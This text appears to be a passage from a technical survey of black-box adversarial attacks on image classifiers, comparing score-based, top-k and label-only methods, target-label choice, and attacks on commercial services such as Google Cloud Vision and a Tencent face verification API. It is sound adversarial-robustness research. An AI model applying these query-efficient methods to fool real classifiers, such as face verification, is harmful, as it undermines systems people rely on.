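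The approach from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 90 steps and no queries. The NES version needs queries during this stage because it can measure the target's score only while the target is in the victim's list. A variant, PRISM_R, computes each gradient on a random subset of the surrogates, so successive attempts differ more.

Juuti and colleagues tested these attacks at k = 1 with a budget of 0.05. In the table below, "Transfer" starts from the original image, uses the same surrogates and queries new versions up to 1,000 times, the same limit as PRISM_R. The combined attack tries one transferred example, then PRISM up to query 50, PRISM_R up to query 1,000, and NES from the target image up to query 100,000.

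| Victim model | NES alone: success | Mean queries | Transfer: success | PRISM_R: success | Median queries | Combined: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 88% | 44,158 | 26% | 75% | 14 | 94% | 13,477 |
| ResNet-101 | 89% | 32,864 | 83% | 93% | 12 | 100% | 2,882 |
| VGG-16 | 94% | 28,875 | 82% | 90% | 13 | 97% | 3,497 |
| ResNet-152 | 91% | 34,689 | 84% | 96% | 11 | 100% | 1,419 |

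The query counts include only successful attacks. On three of the four networks, PRISM_R did about as well as NES with roughly a thousandth of the queries. NES alone had no successes within 1,000 queries, which is unsurprising given the minimum number it needs.

Most of that saving came from the surrogates. On those three networks, plain transfer succeeded on 82% to 84% of the images. Starting from a target image added 8 to 12 points there, and 49 points on InceptionV3, where transfer was poor. Juuti and colleagues blame the poor transfer on resizing, because they made all their images 224 pixels wide and InceptionV3 enlarges its input to 299, which blurs a carefully tuned perturbation.

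The combined attack's mean query count on InceptionV3 covers two very different groups of images. Its surrogate stages solved 74% of the images with about 107 queries on average. The remaining 20 successes must have needed about 63,000 queries each on average, well above the mean for NES alone. So images that the surrogate stages fail to solve tend to be hard for NES too, and the attacker still has to make all the extra queries that truncation requires for them.

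The choice of surrogates mattered as much here as in the full-score attacks. Against InceptionV3, PRISM succeeded on 2% of images with one surrogate and 69% with ten. Against VGG-16, adding the closely related VGG-11 as the eighth surrogate raised the success rate from 54% to 85%.

They also tried the method on Google Cloud Vision, using a picture of skiers that Ilyas and colleagues had already attacked there. Because the service's labels didn't match those of the surrogates, Juuti's team queried every intermediate image instead of waiting for the final limit. With a budget of 0.10, the attack took about 500 queries on average and cost $0.60. They estimated that the earlier attack took 20,000 queries and cost about $26. The comparison uses only one picture, and the service had changed since the earlier attack, whose adversarial example no longer fooled it.

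PRISM hardly uses the visible score. It checks for success using the label alone, and uses the score only to mark images on which the target reached at least 20%, so that it can return to one of them after repeated failures.

### Later attacks on truncated output

A search for later work can easily turn up irrelevant papers, because "top-k" in a title often refers to the attacker's goal rather than the number of scores shown. For example, *GSBA$^K$* (2025) presents an untargeted attack that aims to push the correct labels out of the top K predictions, and a targeted attack that aims to replace all K of them with labels chosen in advance. The attacker can read the prediction probabilities throughout, so the paper addresses a harder task with more information and doesn't deal with truncated output.

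Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to the top-k setting in their 2023 survey. Their version starts from an image of the target class and proposes changes that bring it closer to the original while keeping the target in the top k. The NES version tightens the limit on distance from the original once the loss falls below a fixed threshold, but a fixed threshold made Square Attack even less effective. They therefore started with a threshold of 1 and halved it whenever ten iterations in a row failed to produce a useful image at a smaller distance.

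In a targeted test at k = 1 with up to 100,000 queries, the adapted Square Attack clearly outperformed the NES version as the number of queries grew. Suya and colleagues report a success rate of just over 30% for Square Attack but don't say how many queries that took. If the figure refers to the full 100,000, the NES version must have succeeded less often than that. Yet Juuti and colleagues measured 88% to 94% for the NES version with the same query limit and a slightly smaller perturbation budget. The choice of images alone can't explain such a large difference, and settings such as the threshold and the size of the reductions are more likely causes. Until someone runs both attacks with the same tuning, it is doubtful that Square Attack outperforms NES in this setting.

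The adapted attack also mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the top label. An attack that has access to the top score as well as the label should do at least as well, since it could ignore the score. Suya and colleagues tried to improve label-only attacks by using the visible score, but their preliminary experiments suggested that this isn't straightforward.

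## How much are scores worth compared with labels alone?

SignFlip's lead over an attack that could also read a score is surprising, because for most images the label gives an attacker no feedback. If a small change lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.84 to 0.83, an attacker who sees only the label can't detect it. Gradient estimation and random search then stall, just as they do when the target label is missing from a truncated list.

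A tiny change to an image can alter its label only near a decision boundary, where the top label switches from one class to another, so label-only attacks work mostly there. A targeted attacker starts from an image of the target class, as in the top-k setting, and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. To find that point by binary search, the attacker queries the image halfway between the two images, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the distance between them.

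*SurFree* (2020) traces these ideas to work on removing watermarks from images. Papers in that field, dating back to 1997, already used the binary search and estimated the gradient at the boundary.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and tested it on two Clarifai models. In each round, the attack takes a random sideways step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then a short step towards the original. It keeps only images that still get the attacker's chosen wrong label. The sideways steps search for places where the region of images with that label extends closer to the original.

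The walk's final changes to the image can be as small as those of white-box attacks, but reaching them typically takes hundreds of thousands of queries, according to *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018). They sped up the walk by drawing the sideways steps from smooth noise patterns and tilting them towards a surrogate model's gradient. In targeted attacks on InceptionV3 with 15,000 queries, the original walk succeeded on 31% of images. Smooth noise raised this to 40%, and adding the surrogate raised it to 63%.

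With 10,000 queries, the original walk succeeded on 23% of images and the version with a surrogate on 50%. The full-score NES attack on the same network needed 11,550 queries to succeed on half of its images. One surrogate therefore made up for most of the missing scores, although the label-only attacks had a looser limit on how much they could change an image. Brunner and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 length of 25.89, equivalent to moving every value by 0.05, but the walk could distribute that length unevenly across the values.

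### A gradient from labels

HopSkipJump, from 2020, replaces the random walk with an estimate of the direction that leads away from the boundary into the target's region. It finds the boundary by binary search, estimates that direction, takes a step along it and searches for the boundary again. For an image $x_b$ on the boundary and random directions $u_i$, the estimate has the form

$$\hat n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_b + \sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

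where φ is 1 if the victim model returns the target label and −1 if it doesn't. This is the NES idea with a yes or no in place of the change in loss.

In the earlier example of an image with two pixel values, the target's lead over its rivals might have slopes of 0.4 and −0.2. The direction (1, 0.5) raises the lead, so the attack keeps it. The direction (−0.5, 1) lowers the lead, so the attack reverses it to (0.5, −1). The average of these two directions is (0.75, −0.25), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the true gradient after two queries.

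When the boundary is flat and the number of queries $N$ is far smaller than the dimension $d$, the cosine between the label-only gradient estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{2N/\pi d}$. Fifty queries on an InceptionV3 image give a cosine of 0.011. NES gets slightly less, 0.010, from 25 pairs with full scores, because it uses two queries for each direction. A one-sided estimate from scores would reach 0.014 with the same fifty queries. So an attacker who is exactly on a flat boundary loses little by having only labels. The larger disadvantages are having to start from a different photograph, return to the boundary after every step, and deal with boundaries that curve.

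### Searching over directions and signs

RayS, also from 2020, is designed for ℓ∞ budgets. It assigns each pixel value a sign, up or down, and measures how far all the values must move together before the label changes. It then reverses signs in smaller and smaller blocks, much as SignHunter does, and keeps a reversal if it shortens that distance.

RayS works well for untargeted attacks. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran it against DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, it succeeded on 93.4% of images within 5,000 queries. In targeted attacks, it succeeded on none, even with a budget of 0.2. RayS starts by increasing every pixel value, and moving in that direction almost never leads to one particular class out of a thousand.

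SignFlip, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (a different group from those behind ZOO and the diffusion attack), avoids this problem by starting from an image of the target class. The targeted version works as follows:

1. Move the starting image towards the original by binary search until it is near the boundary.
2. Shift every pixel value up or down at random by a small amount, initially 0.004, and tighten the limit on distance from the original by the same amount. Keep the new image if it still has the target label.
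3. Reverse the direction of a random 0.1% or so of the changes. Keep the result if it still has the target label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the limit reaches the perturbation budget.

Each round takes two queries. In a test on 100 ImageNet images, 49.3% of the tightening steps and 24.2% of the reversals kept the target label. Every successful tightening step lowered the target's probability, while some successful reversals raised it. The attacker never learns which reversals raised it. But near the boundary, a reversal that lowers the target's probability is likely to lose the label, so checking the label alone filters out many of these.

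Chen and colleagues also attacked a commercial face verification service from Tencent, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. Two example attacks brought the change down to 0.062 after 262 and 432 queries. This is an easy case because the service has only two possible answers.

### Noise as a stand-in for the score

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reused their attack for the top-k setting and replaced the missing score with a measure of how well the target label survives random noise. They first turned the target's rank in the visible list into a number, $R(x) = k - \mathrm{rank}(t \mid x)$. With five labels visible, a target in first place gets 4 and a target in fifth place gets 0. They then averaged this number over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

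$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x + \mu\delta_i)$$

Here each entry of $\delta_i$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and μ was 0.001. If only the top label is visible, the average is the share of noisy copies that the classifier still assigns the target label. That share is nearly 1 for an image well inside the target's region, but it might be 30 out of 50 for an image close to the boundary.

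Each stand-in score took 50 queries and each gradient estimate needed 50 scores, so one estimate took 2,500 queries. The table compares this attack with the two that use real scores. All three were targeted attacks on InceptionV3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The costs are based on the paper's historical price of $2.40 per thousand queries.

| What the attacker sees | Images | Success | Median queries | Cost per image |
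|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Removing the last score multiplied the median number of queries by 54. Nearly all of the increase comes from using 50 queries to compute each stand-in for the missing score, since the median number of rounds rose only from about 970 to 1,080.

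Estimating each stand-in score from 50 noisy copies uses labels inefficiently. The noise moves an image across the boundary less than a typical NES probe does, so most of the copies would get the same label, and a single query would give the attacker nearly as much information. By the formula for a flat boundary, 2,500 queries in different directions would give a cosine of 0.077. NES with 25 pairs uses the same number of queries but would give only 0.010, even if every stand-in score were exact. The 2.7 million queries therefore reflect the inefficiency of this method more than the value of a score.

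### Why the attack with a score lost

In the comparison that SignFlip mostly won, Suya and colleagues gave NES and their top-k version of Square Attack the top label's score and allowed 100,000 queries. By default, their experiments limited perturbations to 16/255 (about 0.063) and used 100 ImageNet images that all the victim models classified correctly.

The size of SignFlip's lead is unclear. Suya and colleagues report a 20% success rate for the best label-only attack at 10,000 queries. Their own score-based attack succeeded over 30% of the time, but that rate probably refers to the full 100,000 queries, so the two figures don't show that the score-based attack did better.

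They also report that full-score attacks succeed on nearly every image within 10,000 queries, so at that limit the complete list of scores raises success from 20% to almost 100%. Their results give no evidence that the top score alone raises success.

One reason may be that an attacker who sees only the top score (k = 1) can see the target's probability only when the target is the top class. Like an attacker with labels alone, this attacker has to start from an image of the target class and keep the target as the top class throughout. An attacker who sees every score can start from the original photograph and gradually raise the target's probability from near zero.

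Label-only attacks had also received much more work than attacks for top-k output. The survey lists 22 label-only attacks that need neither extra data nor surrogates, but only one attack for top-k output. SignFlip came from the more developed group, while the new version of Square Attack was a first attempt. Square Attack may also suit the task badly, because it was built to add patches to the original photograph. When the starting image shows the target class, a large patch can erase the features that make the classifier assign the target label.

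None of this explains why NES fell so far behind Square Attack. In tests by Juuti and colleagues, NES had succeeded on 88% to 94% of images with the same query limit and a tighter budget. The choice of victims doesn't explain the gap either, since they were ordinary ImageNet networks, including InceptionV3, the original victim.

The implementation is therefore the most likely cause. With the original settings, NES needs at least 22,000 queries to reduce the distance to 0.063, and a badly chosen loss threshold could use up the remaining queries.

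An NES attack that performed as well as it did for Juuti's team would far outperform the new version of Square Attack, and might also outperform SignFlip. The evidence that seeing scores doesn't help therefore rests partly on a baseline that was probably too weak.

### GuidedRay and other attacks from 2026

GuidedRay adapts RayS to targeted attacks by finding a better starting direction. It takes a reference image of the target class and alters it by rotation, cropping, colour changes or noise. For each pixel value, it records only whether the altered reference is brighter or darker than the original photograph. It then uses one query to test whether moving every value in its recorded direction produces the target label. If it does, the attack uses the RayS search to shorten the distance. If not, it tries another alteration.

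Yuan and colleagues found that such directions need to be aimed at the target class and varied. On ImageNet, 10.1% of the directions from target-class references reached the target class at some distance, compared with 0.5% of those from other classes. In 100 trials with 200 directions each, RayS found at least one direction that worked in 6% of trials, while the most varied sets based on target-class references did so in 55%.

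These are their targeted results on 1,000 images per dataset. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for ImageNet, and every attack except RayS received one reference image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | ImageNet: 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Tangent | 9.1% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
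| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay's failures on ImageNet come almost entirely from the first stage, where it searches for a working direction. With one reference, it found a direction for only 42.0% of images even with 10,000 queries. Its success rate at 5,000 queries was 40.2%, so it solved nearly every image for which it found a direction. Using 30 references raised that success rate to 77.4%, but the rival attacks never had more than one.

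Some of the figures for the first stage are inconsistent. The one-query test reportedly accepted 47.2% of directions from unaltered ImageNet references, while a scan of 200 distances found that only 10.1% of such directions worked at any of them. A test at one distance shouldn't pass more directions than the full scan. The scan kept pixel values within the valid range, and the formula for the test doesn't include this limit, which might explain the difference.

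On small images, label-only attacks have come fairly close to older attacks that use full scores. In 2018, the random-group estimator of Bhagoji and colleagues succeeded on 97% of CIFAR-10 images using full scores, about 8,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.031. GuidedRay, a label-only attack, reached 81.0% with 5,000 queries and a similar perturbation budget, or 91.1% with ten references, although it was tested on a different network.

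On ImageNet the gap is still wide. Square Attack with full scores solved half of its targeted InceptionV3 images within 2,859 queries at a budget of 0.05. GuidedRay with one reference solved only 40.2% of its images after 5,000 queries, even though it could change each pixel value four times as much. The networks differ again, but DenseNet-121 would have to be far harder to attack than InceptionV3 to explain the gap.

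Defended networks remain difficult to attack. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, while the best label-only attack it was compared with succeeded on 1.3%.

Other recent label-only work is harder to compare. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, estimate the boundary's direction in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. They measure success by structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. After 5,000 queries in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, their images averaged 0.906 and HopSkipJump's averaged 0.569. These averages don't show how many images would fit within an ℓ∞ budget. Their attack also sometimes adjusts its starting point by gradient descent on a classification loss,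 which requires more than the victim model's labels.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) builds on RayS but covers only untargeted attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) states that label-only attacks still take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

GuidedRay's tests include neither SignFlip nor an attack that reads the top score, so they don't settle the question that the 2023 survey raised. Settling it would require comparing a well-tuned NES attack at k = 1, SignFlip and GuidedRay on the same images and victim model, with the same references and budget.

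## How should a target label be chosen, and how much does the choice matter?

Most of the targeted tests described so far used a target drawn at random from the wrong labels. Suya and colleagues (2019) always used the label with the lowest probability, and BASES used target labels that came with its test images. The choice of target can change the success rate more than switching to a different attack does.

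### Best, average and worst cases

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defined three cases for choosing the target label. In the average case, the attacker picks the target at random from the incorrect labels. In the best case, the attacker runs the attack against every incorrect label and reports the one that was easiest to reach. The worst case is the same, except that the attacker reports the label that was hardest to reach.

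Attacking every incorrect label takes nine attacks per image with ten classes. It would take 999 on ImageNet, so Carlini and Wagner tried 100 random labels instead. The easiest of 100 random labels is, on average, about the tenth easiest of all 999. Sampling therefore makes the best case look a little harder than it is and the worst case a little easier.

An attacker who has the network's weights can try every target label with only more computing time, but a black-box attacker also needs more queries. At Square Attack's mean of 4,584 queries per target on InceptionV3, trying every label would take about 4.6 million queries for one image. Black-box papers therefore usually estimate difficulty from the scores of the unaltered image. They call the highest-scoring wrong label the "best" or "easiest" target and the lowest-scoring label the "worst" or "hardest", without having tried the others.

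Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on every label and keeping the result closest to the original input. By that reasoning, the gap between Square Attack's untargeted and targeted query counts is roughly the difference between best-case and average-case target labels. A targeted test that always targets the classifier's second most likely label is close to an untargeted test.

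### The same attack under different rules

*GSBA$^K$* reports how two full-score attacks did under three rules. The victim was an InceptionV3 network retrained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes. These are the success rates on 100 images, with an ℓ2 budget of 4:

| Attack | Query limit | Highest-scoring wrong label | Random wrong label | Lowest-scoring label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
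| Square Attack | 10,000 | 79% | 32% | 10% |
| GSBA | 10,000 | 81% | 41% | 15% |
| Square Attack | 40,000 | 94% | 58% | 28% |
| GSBA | 40,000 | 96% | 75% | 63% |

GSBA did better than Square Attack in every row. But if one paper had tested Square Attack on the highest-scoring labels and another had tested GSBA on random ones, the success rates would have been 79% for Square Attack and 41% for GSBA, and a reader would have concluded that Square Attack was better. A targeted success rate means little unless the paper states how it chose the targets. The query limit matters as well, because more queries narrow the gap between the rules for choosing targets, from 66 percentage points to 33 for GSBA.

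The rule made much less difference to BASES, the attack that searches over the weights of 20 surrogates. Cai and colleagues compared three kinds of target on 100 images, with DenseNet-121 as the victim:

| Target label | Average starting probability | Success | Mean queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked wrong label | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Label supplied with the image | 0.0000089 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
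| Lowest-ranked label | 0.000000017 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

The correct label started at about 0.8. At these average probabilities, the highest-ranked wrong label was 2.3 behind it in logits and the lowest-ranked label 17.6 behind, yet the harder target cost only about one extra query. (If these means leave out failures, counting the three at 50 queries each would raise the last one to about 3.6.)

The choice of target may still matter despite these results. The median was one query in all three rows, so for most images the first example transferred and the search never began. With 20 surrogates and a budget of 16/255, nearly every attack succeeds, so a harder target would make little measurable difference.

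The effect of target choice is clear in weaker attacks. In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) made examples on one network, tried them on others without any feedback, and sorted the results by the target's original rank. Their best method succeeded on 38.0% of images when the target ranked 2nd, just behind the correct label. The rate fell to 21.1% at rank 10, 11.2% at rank 100, 5.1% at rank 500 and 1.7% at rank 1,000. The drop from rank 2 to rank 10 was 16.9 percentage points, almost as large as the 19.4-point drop from rank 10 to rank 1,000. Newer transfer attacks do much better. A random target has an average rank of about 500.

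Some rules for choosing a target are used for convenience. For one comparison on a smaller version of ImageNet, Cai and colleagues gave each image the label that follows its true label in the list. The difficulty of that target depends on how the list happens to be ordered. In ImageNet's own list, more than a hundred dog breeds appear in a row, so the label after a dog breed is usually another breed.

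Cai and colleagues compared BASES with TREMBA but chose the targets differently for each. They ran TREMBA on the six targets, all animals, for which trained generators were available, and BASES on the target labels supplied with the images. Part of the difference between their success rates could come from the targets, though it is hard to say which method this helped.

### Some classes are easier to reach than others

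A label's rank depends on the photograph, but some labels may be easier to reach from almost any photograph. An attack that adds the same pattern to every image is a good way to look for them. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack, UnivIntruder, in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. It uses CLIP, a public model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to optimise a single pattern that makes images match the target class's name more closely. The attack does not need to query the victim model.

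With a budget of 32/255, or about 0.125, the attack had these success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Target | Average over seven network families | VGG networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 98.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Cat | 96.3% | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Car | 95.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| Horse | 90.6% | 80.9% | 96.1% |
| Dog | 90.1% | 84.1% | 98.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attack is robust to the choice of target. The averages support this, but on VGG networks, attacks targeting "horse" failed about seven times as often as those targeting "truck". On vision transformers, the results for all five targets were within three points of one another, so a class that is hard to reach on one network may be easy to reach on another.

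The main tests used one target label per dataset, always class number 8. On CIFAR-100 this was "bicycle", and the attack succeeded on 95.3% of images for ResNet networks. On ImageNet it was "hen", and the success rate averaged 69.7% across seven families of networks. One label out of a hundred or a thousand can't show how much the classes differ as targets, so neither figure is a good estimate for a random target.

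The results for "hen" suggest that classes might differ partly because some have many similar labels. "Hen" came first on 69.7% of images but was among the top five on 95.5%. On Swin, a type of transformer, the figures were 40.8% and 99.7%. Xu and colleagues point to the many labels in ImageNet that are similar to "hen", such as "partridge". In one example, with a smaller budget, a VGG network gave an altered photograph of a monkey 35% for "hen" and 26% for "partridge". A pattern that makes a picture more like a hen also makes it more like other birds, whose labels can then outrank "hen".

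### Why the highest-ranked wrong label need not be the easiest

A classifier's scores show how far each label is behind, but not how quickly it could catch up. For a classifier whose logits change linearly with the pixels, the ℓ2 distance to the point where label $j$ draws level with the current label $y$ is

$$r_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator is the slope, which is how fast the gap closes per unit of distance when the attacker moves in the best direction.

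For the photograph with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, dog is 2 behind cat and fox is 3 behind. If the slope is 1 for dog and 3 for fox, reaching dog takes a change of length 2 and reaching fox takes a change of length 1. Fox is then the easier target, even though its probability is lower (0.042 compared with 0.114).

In this linear case, no other label can overtake "cat" before the nearest one does. A more distant target may also have to beat labels that overtake "cat" along the way. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker should divide the gap by the sum of the absolute slopes instead, because every pixel value can move by the full ε.

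Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into a rule for picking targets. (Their lemma, as printed, has the wrong sign and omits a constant term, but the argument holds.) MALT takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong labels, divides each label's gap by its slope to estimate its distance, and attacks the nine nearest. They compared it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defended networks, which targets the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in its targeted attacks. In two of their ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded with labels ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

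Such cases are rare. On five defended ImageNet networks, MALT lowered accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, which is one to three images out of 5,000. On CIFAR-100 the difference was between 0 and 0.07 points. So either the nine highest-scoring labels nearly always include one that works, or the other attacks in AutoAttack succeed when none of the nine does. Melamed and colleagues also tried considering all 1,000 labels instead of the top 100 on one network, and the accuracy was the same.

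MALT also ran about five times faster on ImageNet. Most of that saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks.

All of this requires the network's weights. An attacker who has only enough queries to try one target has more to gain from choosing it well than someone who can try nine, but these white-box results don't show how much more.

### Estimating every label's distance from the same queries

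An attacker who sees all the scores can estimate these distances without knowing the weights. Each query returns the log-probability of every class, so the attacker can also use the pairs of probes that NES sends for one target to estimate the slopes for all the others.

Suppose σ is 0.01. In one probe, cat leads dog by 1.99 and fox by 2.97. In the opposite probe, it leads them by 2.01 and 3.03. Dividing the differences by 2σ gives slopes of −1 for dog's gap and −3 for fox's along this direction. The attacker repeats this for $m$ random directions. If $s_{ij}$ is the slope of label $j$'s gap along direction $i$, then

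$$\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_{ij}^2}$$

This works because the slope along a standard normal direction is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the length of the gradient. With 25 pairs, the typical error in the estimated length is about 14%. The same 50 queries estimate the gradient's direction very badly, with a cosine of 0.01, but the formula for $r_j$ uses only the length.

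An attacker could therefore rank all 999 wrong labels with 50 queries, less than 0.5% of the median for NES attacks. The label that looks nearest will often rank first partly by chance, so it would make sense to use another 50 queries to check the top few. The ranking also assumes that the slopes stay roughly the same on the way to the target. Melamed and colleagues found that this approximately holds for defended networks, although the logits changed less smoothly in the example where the label ranked 52nd.

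With top-k output, the attacker can do this only for visible labels. In the earlier top-5 example, "tabby" had 0.71, "tiger cat" 0.18 and "Persian cat", in fifth place, 0.005. The attacker knows only that each of the 995 hidden labels is at least 4.96 behind "tabby" in logits, and doesn't know their slopes. "Tiger cat" is 1.37 behind, so with a slope of 1 its distance is 1.37. A hidden label that is 5 behind with a slope of 5 would be nearer, at a distance of 1, but no query at this point would reveal it. A service that returns ten labels would have hidden both of MALT's successful targets.

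A surrogate could supply the missing slopes, as long as its gradients have similar relative lengths to the victim's.

### Choosing targets by meaning

Rules based on scores pick a different target for each image and each classifier, which makes classifiers hard to compare. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, proposed choosing targets by the meaning of the labels instead. They used a pretrained model to turn each ImageNet class name into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two names by the cosine between their lists. For each class they recorded the most similar and the least similar other class. They built this table of targets once, and it works for any image and any classifier that uses those labels.

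Three models served as sources of similarity between labels: BERT and TinyLlama, trained on text alone, and CLIP, trained on images and text. They were compared with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree. To use WordNet, somebody has to match each label to a place in the tree. WordNet also gives many distant pairs the same similarity, so the choice of the "least similar" label is often arbitrary.

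They then ran five attacks on three ImageNet networks. Averaged over the 15 combinations, attacks succeeded 55.3% of the time when the target was the most similar label according to CLIP, and 39.2% when it was the least similar. WordNet gave 55.6% and 43.8%, so CLIP was about as good at finding easy targets and better at finding hard ones. The least similar labels according to BERT and TinyLlama were also harder to reach than WordNet's, but their most similar labels were harder to reach than CLIP's, with success rates of 47.7% and 45.9%.

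These averages hide how much the effect depends on the attack. These are the targeted success rates with CLIP's choices, averaged over the three networks:

| Attack | Most similar label | Least similar label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| MIM (gradient steps with momentum) | 97.7% | 92.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 19.3% | 0.3% |
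| SPSA (random probes) | 26.3% | 0.3% |

PGD reached almost every target, so the choice of target made no difference. The three weaker attacks succeeded occasionally with some choices of target and almost never with others. Their settings may partly explain the low success rates, since Carlini and Wagner reported success on every image in their own tests.

SPSA is the only one of the five attacks that does not use the network's weights, so its results matter most for black-box attacks. With either kind of target, it changed the network's output from the correct label to a wrong one on at least 90% of images. The meaning of the target affected only whether the new label was the one the attacker wanted.

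Filus and Cruz-Duarte did not include random targets in the comparison, so the results don't show where the usual rule falls between these extremes. The label with the most similar name also isn't necessarily the easiest target for a particular image, for the same reason that the label with the highest score isn't. But a table based on meaning is clearly better for comparing classifiers than one that changes with every model, because it provides a fixed standard.

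### Visible labels are easy and damaging ones are usually hidden

Truncated output makes the choice harder because it tends to show the attacker the least useful targets. In the list for the cat photograph, the four wrong labels are three other kinds of cat and a lynx. The attacker can see their scores, which start fairly close behind the score for "tabby", but changing "tabby" to "tiger cat" does hardly any harm. The list omits the score for "toaster", which would be a serious error.

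The transfer results of Gao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much harder it is to target a hidden label than a visible one. Their attack succeeded on 21% to 38% of images when the target label ranked in the top ten, where a service that shows ten labels would display it. When the target ranked 100th or lower, and so would be hidden, the attack succeeded on 11% or fewer.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte measured how serious the errors were, on a scale from 0 for no error to 1 for the class that the network treats as most different. For targets chosen using CLIP, the average was 0.13 for similar targets and 0.31 for distant ones. Distant targets therefore produced worse errors on average, even though fewer attacks reached them. However, much of that average comes from white-box attacks, which use gradients that a top-k attacker does not have.

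Similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to harm. An app that mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible relative makes a dangerous error even though the two labels are close in meaning, and the dangerous label may well be visible. A hidden label can also be harmless, since a list of ten labels for a photograph of a dog leaves out most of ImageNet's dog breeds. The total number of classes matters too. With ten classes and five visible scores, a random wrong label would be visible 44% of the time.

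An attacker who can accept any of several target labels is more likely to find one among the visible labels. If labels were ranked at random, the chance that at least one of 50 acceptable labels appears in the top ten would be about 37%, compared with 0.9% for a single label. The real chance is lower for a group of related labels that has nothing to do with the photograph, because related labels tend to rise and fall together. Accepting several labels doesn't help at k = 1, because the only visible label is the correct one.

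An attacker who wants a particular hidden label can start from an image of the target class, which takes the number of queries described earlier, or use a public model to get the label into the visible output. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that using a public model can work well. Their pattern for "hen" put that label in the top five on 95.5% of ImageNet images without any queries, so an attacker with top-5 output could then read its score and continue from there. But the pattern was two and a half times the usual limit of 0.05, so the attacker would still have to shrink the change.

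They also tested the pattern as a starting point for SignFlip, which needs only the top label. Against ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, it reduced the mean number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed 12 or fewer. A hidden label is therefore much less of an obstacle when the attacker has a public model that encodes the label's meaning.

### Filling the first K places with chosen labels

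If the service shows a list of labels, changing only the first may not hide what the picture shows. Someone who sees "toaster" followed by "tabby" and "tiger cat" may guess that it shows a cat. *GSBA$^K$* tries to fill all of the first K places with labels the attacker has chosen, in any order. K is the number of places to fill, not the number of scores shown, since the attacker sees every score.

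The attack starts from the original photograph and probes the classifier with smooth random noise, giving more weight to probes that raise the probabilities of several target labels at once. Suppose three target labels have probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12 and already fill the first three places. One probe raises each by 0.01, while another raises only the third, by 0.03, and slightly lowers the other two. If the targets keep their places under both probes, the attack multiplies the number of labels that rose by their total gain, so the first probe gets a weight of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 and the second gets 1 × 0.03 = 0.03. Once all K target labels are on top, the attack follows the decision boundary to make the change to the photograph smaller.

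These are the targeted success rates on ResNet-50, with 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images, an ℓ2 budget of 4 and up to 40,000 queries:

| Places to fill | GSBA | Square Attack, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 78.8% | 31.8% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 19.7% |

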